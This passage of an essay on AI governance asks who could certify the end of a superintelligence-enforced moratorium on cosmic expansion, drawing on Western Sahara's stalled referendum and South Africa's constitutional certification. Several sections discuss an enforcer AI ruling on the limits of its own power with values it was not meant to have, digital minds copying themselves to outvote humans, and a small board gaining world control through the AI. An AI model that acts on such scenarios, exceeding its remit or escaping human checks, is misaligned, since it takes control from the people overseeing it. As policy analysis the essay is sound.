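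Sovereign states can also break a treaty and accept the consequences, or set up a rival organisation. People living under an unbeatable enforcer could do none of this effectively unless its instructions allowed it. They could renounce the moratorium, but the enforcer would still stop their probes.

The whaling ban may have lasted partly because it was easy to leave. Norway, Iceland and Japan could hunt without getting the ban repealed, so they had less reason to bargain for its repeal. If an enforcer upheld a moratorium on cosmic expansion, dissatisfied governments would have to stay and keep arguing. That might lead to a compromise or to centuries of resentment with no outlet.

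A moratorium could not just copy the whaling convention's exits, because a single government that left could do far more damage than Japan does by killing a few hundred whales a year. The Antarctic exit is a better model, because it opens only after many parties have voted for change. If three-quarters of the parties adopted an allocation and a few holdouts then blocked its ratification for three years, the enforcer could let any party launch within its share and the agreed limits.

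With ten parties, each independently 90% likely to consent, requiring a three-quarters majority instead of unanimity would raise the chance of success at the first vote from 35% to 93%. It would not help if most of the parties wanted to expand but could not agree on the shares, or if more than a quarter of them opposed ending the moratorium, as in the whaling commission.

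## Who could declare the matter settled

If a treaty lets parties launch once three-quarters of them have voted for an allocation, someone has to confirm that they have. An enforcer that stops every probe cannot act on rumours or on one government's announcement. It needs a certifier, a person or body with the authority to determine that a condition for ending the moratorium has been met.

### Three separate powers

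Ending the moratorium involves three powers: making the settlement, finding that it meets the end condition, and lifting the ban. Past moratoriums have often given these powers to the same body or left one unassigned. The members of the International Whaling Commission hold all three, so governments that want whaling to stay illegal also vote on whether the conditions for resuming it have been met. The 2015 summit on genome editing called for a broad consensus but did not assign anyone to decide whether one had been reached.

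If the moratorium ends on a fixed date, the certifier has little to do. If it ends with an agreed allocation, the certifier has to count ratifications and check that the treaty covers what it should. If it ends when deliberation is complete, almost everything depends on the certifier, because every test for completeness leaves so much to judgment.

Whoever lifts the ban should have almost no discretion. They should have to lift it once the certifier issues a valid finding, since the power to refuse would give them another veto over the process. They also shouldn't be able to lift it without a finding, because that would make the certifier pointless.

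### What was wrong with the treaty of 1700

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* discusses an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England traded Canada for the Milky Way. The treaty had signatories, but nobody to certify it. The paper calls it illegitimate because the powers of 1700 did not speak for later people and could not give informed consent to a deal they did not understand. In 1700 nobody had measured the distance to any star except the Sun, and astronomers did not establish that other galaxies existed until the 1920s.

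The Treaty of Tordesillas had both faults too. The forum post *Carving up the future* recounts that Spain and Portugal finished dividing the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return in March 1493. They had no maps, only accounts of a single voyage to the Caribbean, and Europeans did not yet agree that he had found a new continent. The people who lived there had no part in the talks. Brazilians still speak Portuguese because of the treaty, so even a settlement that other countries largely ignored can have lasting effects.

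No existing body both represents everyone affected and knows enough to declare the claims settled. The United Nations comes closest to representing everyone alive, but it has no mandate from anyone born later, and its delegates know no more than anyone else about whether digital minds can suffer. A conference of physicists and philosophers would be better informed but would represent even fewer people.

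Waiting can help people learn more, but it does very little to make the decision more representative. At present birth rates, another century would add about 13 billion people to those who could have a say. If the future might hold 10⁵² people, as one critic of *AI 2040* supposed, nearly all of them would still have no say. A certifier that required a mandate from everyone affected could therefore never lift the ban. A settlement can address this objection only through its terms, for example by letting later people revise the limits on what owners may do.

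Informed consent is easier to examine. A certifier could ask whether the parties knew roughly what they were dividing, what people could do with it, and which dangers physicists had not ruled out. It could send back a treaty if the signatories had plainly not understood it, much as a court can set aside a contract.

### Judgment by governments

The night-watchman post requires a consensus of major powers to change the AI's duties, and the same consensus could certify the end of the moratorium. These governments are the most able to wreck a settlement, and they are few enough to negotiate seriously. If they all agree that the matter is settled, nobody else is likely to reopen it by force. But the signatories of the imaginary treaty of 1700 were also the major powers of their day, and their agreement did not make the treaty legitimate.

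The rule should not list those powers by name, because lists go out of date. The post compares such a list to a hypothetical old treaty that still gave the Vatican a large say in world affairs. The United Nations Charter is a real example. It was signed in 1945 and names five permanent members of the Security Council, each with a veto. The text still lists the Soviet Union, which no longer exists, and the Republic of China, whose government has not held the seat since 1971. India, the world's most populous country, has no permanent seat and cannot get one unless all five permanent members ratify the change.

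If a test replaced the list, governments would try to pass it. If the ability to launch probes earned a vote, for example, they would have a new reason to build launchers, which a moratorium is supposed to discourage. The treaty would also need someone to decide who had passed and could therefore vote.

A treaty among all states would be more inclusive, and governments already know how to make one. Its main defect is that states represent people poorly. The 129 least populous members of the United Nations have only about 8% of the world's population but could form a two-thirds majority of the General Assembly. Many governments also do not represent their own citizens.

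The number of states is not fixed, so governments can multiply their votes. In 1945 the Soviet Union obtained separate United Nations seats for Ukraine and Belarus, although it controlled both. The night-watchman post suggests that countries might eventually choose to form a world government, much as the American states did, and says the AI should allow it if nobody is coerced. That government could end the rivalry between states, but it would probably hold all three powers over the moratorium.

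### A vote of everyone

A worldwide referendum would bypass governments and give each person an equal say, which no treaty among states does. Forethought mentions such a vote as a way to amend the nightwatchmen's code, but leaves open how people would decide.

The voters would have little reason to study the question, because one vote among eight billion would almost certainly not change the result. A random sample of a thousand people might do better. They could spend a year hearing evidence, and their vote would usually come within about three percentage points of how everyone would vote after the same preparation. But whoever prepared the evidence would have a great deal of influence, and people living under a dictatorship might not feel free to vote honestly under either method.

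A referendum also needs a list of voters. Deciding who belonged on it was already difficult when all the voters were human, and it becomes much harder if some of them can copy themselves.

Suppose eight billion humans oppose lifting the moratorium and a million digital minds want to lift it. If the digital minds double in number every month, they will be a majority after 13 months, when there will be about 8.2 billion of them. Energy might not limit this growth. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so 8.2 billion minds on equally efficient hardware would need about 160 gigawatts, less than 1% of the power humanity uses now.

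| Voting rule | When the group can lift the ban |
|---|---|
| One vote per mind, simple majority | 13 months |
| One vote per mind, two-thirds majority | 14 months |
| One vote per mind, nine-tenths majority | 17 months |
| Simple majority, but new minds wait 18 years to vote | 19 years and 1 month |
| Each original and all its copies share one vote | Never by copying alone |
| Only minds that existed before the copying began may vote | Never by copying alone |

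Raising the threshold from a half to nine-tenths gains only four months. Making new minds wait until they are 18, as most countries do with children, gains more time but leads to the same result.

A cut-off date would work if it had already passed when it was announced. If governments announced in January that everybody alive in December could vote, the copying would start in January. But a cut-off also excludes people born in the ordinary way. At present birth rates, a fifty-year moratorium would leave about 6.5 billion people born since the cut-off without a vote. Many of them would see little difference between that electorate and the powers of 1700.

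Sharing one vote among an original and its copies avoids this problem for humans, whose children could still have their own votes. The rule seems reasonable for copies made last week. But after a century of separate lives, two copies might have no more in common than two cousins, and each could fairly ask for a full vote. Minds that engineers designed from scratch would have no original to share a vote with.

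A treaty could give such minds a fixed share of the vote, say 10%, however many of them there were. This would stop them from outvoting humanity by multiplying, but the group that copied itself fastest would still dominate the 10%.

### Voters made to order

Whoever creates a mind may also be able to choose its opinions, so counting is only part of the difficulty. A company that wanted to launch could build a million minds that sincerely agreed with it, and rules about copies wouldn't apply if each had a different design. Excluding all digital minds would prevent this, but it would also deny a vote to those with the most to lose if owners were free to mistreat them. For the first decision, it may be safer to give digital minds firm legal protection but little or no voting power, and to vote later on whether to change that.

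This compromise is uncomfortable, because the moral status of digital minds is one of the questions the moratorium was meant to leave time for. But a vote can't be held without some provisional rule about who can take part.

Future people raise a similar problem. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large decisions affect which people are later born, as well as how well they live. If one plan fills a galaxy with monks and another fills it with gamblers, there is no single group of future inhabitants whose consent anyone could seek. Each group would probably approve of the plan that created it, particularly if the founders had chosen their descendants' values. If a certifier asked only whether a plan's future inhabitants would endorse it, almost any plan would pass.

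Asking who might have good reason to object would be more informative. People created to suffer would have good reason, and so would people who could never leave a settlement they hated. A trustee for future people could check a draft treaty for such cases. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can review what public bodies do and publish recommendations, but cannot overrule those bodies. The trustee might have somewhat more power, such as the right to send a draft back once with reasons. A permanent veto would be riskier, because future people could never tell the trustee to stop using it.

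### Western Sahara's missing electorate

Agreeing to hold a vote before agreeing who may take part can leave a dispute open for decades, as it has in Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony on the Atlantic coast of Africa. Morocco controls about 80% of the territory, and the Polisario Front, backed by Algeria, wants an independent state there. In 1988 both sides accepted proposals for a referendum on whether the territory should become independent or join Morocco. The United Nations set up a mission, MINURSO, in 1991 and planned to hold the vote in January 1992.

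Morocco and Polisario disagreed about who was eligible to vote. Polisario wanted an electorate close to the list of about 74,000 Sahrawis counted in a Spanish census of 1974. Morocco wanted to include many more people with family or tribal ties to the territory, many of whom lived in Morocco. Each side could guess how the disputed applicants would vote, so both knew that decisions about eligibility could affect the result.

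MINURSO began identifying voters in August 1994, stopped in 1996 and started again in December 1997. Of the first 147,249 people it identified, it found 84,251 eligible. It then received 79,000 appeals, more than the number of applicants it had turned down. Next it interviewed 51,220 people from three contested tribal groupings and accepted 2,130 of them, about 4%. According to a late 1999 report archived by UNHCR, about three-quarters of the applicants from those groupings interviewed since June had been living in Morocco, and the number of appeals could almost double.

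By then the United Nations had nearly completed the list of voters, but it had no prospect of holding a vote. The parties still disagreed about the appeals and the return of refugees. The settlement plan included no means of enforcement, as the United Nations (2000) noted, so nobody could make either side accept the list.

Diplomats gradually turned from the referendum to other solutions. In October 2025 the Security Council extended the mission for a year and referred to Morocco's plan for self-government under Moroccan sovereignty as a basis for talks (United Nations, 2025). A year later the Council could not agree on another extension. Russia vetoed an American draft, a Russian alternative fell short of the nine votes it needed, and the mandate expired on 31 October 2026 (allAfrica, *UN 'Stands Ready' to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts As Minurso Mission Ends*, 2026). The referendum had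 never taken place. The American draft would have removed the word "referendum" from the mission's name (allAfrica, *Without UN Observers, Western Sahara Risks Military Escalation*, 2026).

The end of the mission did not settle the dispute. Morocco called it a significant step towards closing the matter at the United Nations, while a Sahrawi official called it a victory for his side. The Secretary-General said the people's right to self-determination remained. At the start of December, Africa Intelligence's *How Rabat intends to capitalise on UN mission's withdrawal from Western Sahara* (2026) reported that Morocco planned to lobby to have the territory removed from the United Nations list of non-self-governing territories. Removal would come closest to an official finding that the question was closed. RTVE's *La ONU retira a sus últimos observadores del este del Sáhara Occidental* (2026)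 reports that the last 30 military observers have left the area east of the wall that divides the territory.

In 1988, the parties were not clearly wrong to put off agreeing on who could vote. They might have failed to agree, and then the ceasefire that mostly held from 1991 until 2020 might not have happened. Morocco also had less reason to hurry, because it already controlled most of the territory. Nobody would control other galaxies during an expansion moratorium, so delay would not benefit one side in quite the same way.

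Governments negotiating a moratorium could decide at the outset who can vote, the cut-off for eligibility and how to count copies, even if they left every question about the galaxies for later. Before anyone knows which way digital minds lean, people who want to stay might agree to a voting rule they consider fair. They will find reasons to exclude digital minds once surveys show that most of those minds favour launching.

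### South Africa's Constitutional Court

South Africa's negotiators agreed in advance on who would judge the new constitution and by what standard. In the early 1990s the white minority government and the liberation movements accepted that the country needed a new constitution but disagreed about who should write it. The liberation movements insisted on an elected assembly, while the government and some smaller groups feared what a majority would do with that power. Under a compromise reached in November 1993, voters would elect the assembly, but its text would have to comply with 34 principles that the negotiators had already agreed on, and it could not take effect until a new Constitutional Court certified that it complied.

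The assembly adopted its text in May 1996 with the support of about 86% of its members. The court then held a hearing at which at least 47 advocates represented 29 parties, organisations and individuals, according to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *The Constitutional Court's first ruling*. Those who had lost an argument in the assembly or refused to join it could still be heard, including the Inkatha Freedom Party, which had boycotted the assembly's work.

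On 6 September the judges unanimously refused to certify the text. According to South African History Online, it failed on eight counts. Among other things, the text gave too little protection to certain rights and to the independence of public watchdogs, and took too much power from the provinces. President Nelson Mandela had appointed the judges, and his party held nearly two-thirds of the assembly's seats, yet the refusal caused no crisis. The Los Angeles Times' *High Court Delays S. African Constitution* reported that leaders across the political spectrum welcomed the refusal as lending legitimacy to the process.

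The assembly passed an amended text in October. The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution* (1996) records three days of argument in November and a judgment on 4 December. The court certified the amended text 89 days after refusing the first one.

The judges had to decide only whether the constitution met the agreed principles, not whether it was the best possible one. A certifier's role in the moratorium could be similarly limited. The treaty might require that every living person receive some claim, that people be free to leave any settlement, and that later generations be able to tighten the rules against cruelty. The certifier could then reject an allocation for breaking one of these requirements without judging how many galaxies each country deserved.

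Even a limited job requires judgment. One principle required that the provinces' powers not be substantially less than under the interim constitution. According to South African History Online's summary of the second ruling, the amended text still gave the provinces less power, but the court did not consider the difference substantial. Another court might have disagreed. Judges applying a ban on torturing digital minds would face far harder questions, without centuries of case law to help them.

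South Africa's plan also included a procedure for deadlock. The assembly had two years to finish the draft. If it had not reached a two-thirds majority, the draft would have gone to a panel of experts, then to a referendum with a 60% threshold, and finally to a newly elected assembly. Nepal's first assembly had no comparable procedure and kept extending its own deadline.

The court's certificate was final, and the judges acknowledged that they could not correct even an obvious mistake. South Africans could accept this because Parliament can amend the constitution, and it has done so more than a dozen times. Because a launch could not be undone, the certifier's finding should take effect only after a delay, perhaps a year, in which anyone could bring evidence of fraud or error. By Christiano's estimate, a year's delay would lose about a billionth of the future's value.

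### Whether powerful states would accept a judge

South Africa's politicians had to live in the same country afterwards, and nearly all of them wanted a settlement. Powerful states may be less willing to accept a ruling against them. A commenter on the night-watchman post observes that powerful parties have rarely deferred to impartial judges, even though people with little at stake could always be found. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua, and the United States rejected the judgment. Nigeria, which is less powerful, handed the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon after losing a case at the same court in 2002.

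An enforcer could make even the strongest state comply with a certifier's ruling, but it could not stop states from weakening the certifier in other ways unless the treaty specified how. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body until, in December 2019, it had too few members to hear new cases. A certifier that had to wait fifty years for its only case would need several generations of judges, and any party with a veto over appointments could leave it with none. The treaty could let sitting judges stay until their successors arrived, or fill vacancies by lottery from a list that the parties had approved.

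### Asking an AI what people would agree to

AI might make a different kind of judge possible. The night-watchman post proposes a simulated panel to interpret ambiguous rules, and the same panel could also certify the end of a moratorium. It could include people from every country, think for as long as it needed and hear every argument. Nobody could bribe or threaten its members, and others could repeat the exercise with a different panel to see whether the answer changed.

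The main defect is that nobody could directly check the AI's prediction of the panel's decision. People could test the AI against the real panel on smaller questions, but an AI that predicts the members' views on fishing quotas well might still predict their views on galaxies badly. Small errors also add up when a panel has to be unanimous. Suppose that nine people would all agree to lift the moratorium, and that the AI predicts each person's answer correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. It would predict a unanimous yes only 63% of the time. If one of the nine would refuse, it would wrongly predict unanimity about 3% of the time. Most mistakes would therefore prolong the moratorium, which is the safer error only if people can ask again.

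Choosing the panel is as difficult as choosing an electorate, and the AI's designers would also have to decide what the simulated people should know. A panel that had considered a thousand years of argument might reach conclusions that the people it simulates would find repellent. If the simulations were detailed enough, they might be digital minds with a claim to vote.

The post also proposes settling ambiguous cases by whatever would be a fair bargain between the world powers in proportion to their power. Its author says this rule would need to be specified better. The rule would suit a dispute over fishing rights or borders, where the strong usually get more anyway. But if it decided when the moratorium ended, it would reward governments for building up their strength while waiting, and it would give no weight to people with no power.

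### Leaving it to the enforcer

The simplest arrangement would let the enforcer decide when the end condition holds. Nobody could forge a finding or refuse to carry it out, and the enforcer might well know more than any human court. But it would be ruling on the limits of its own power. Another commenter on the night-watchman post argues that training an AI for this role would probably give it many values besides keeping the peace, so the signatories could not trust it to be politically neutral. If the enforcer concluded after forty years that humanity was still not ready, people could not tell whether it had judged wisely or its training was faulty.

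In practice, the people who controlled the enforcer might make the decision. MacAskill's Forethought essay describes how a project that builds superintelligence could end up governing the world without intending to. Its staff have to align the system with something, such as a chain of command or a written constitution. The obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say where the constitution is unclear and on any changes to it. If the system then does nearly all the world's work, or can overpower everyone else, that board determines what happens next. A treaty that named no certifier could therefore leave the decision to a few directors whom nobody had chosen to make it.

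The night-watchman post suggests dividing the AI into three systems, with one deciding what to do, another checking that the decision is within its remit, and a third acting on it. Suppose that lifting the ban requires all three to approve, and that each has a 1% chance of wrongly approving. If their errors are independent, all three will wrongly approve once in a million cases. But if each also has a 1% chance of wrongly refusing, there is about a 3% chance that at least one will block a valid settlement. These figures would be wrong if the systems shared flaws, as is also true for several nightwatchman designs on one probe.

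A human certifier could replace the system that does the checking. The enforcer would then stop launches until the certifier ruled, and could neither make the ruling itself nor ignore it. If the certifier missed a set deadline, the treaty could send the question to a second body the parties chose at the start, as South Africa's plan would have sent a deadlocked draft to the voters.
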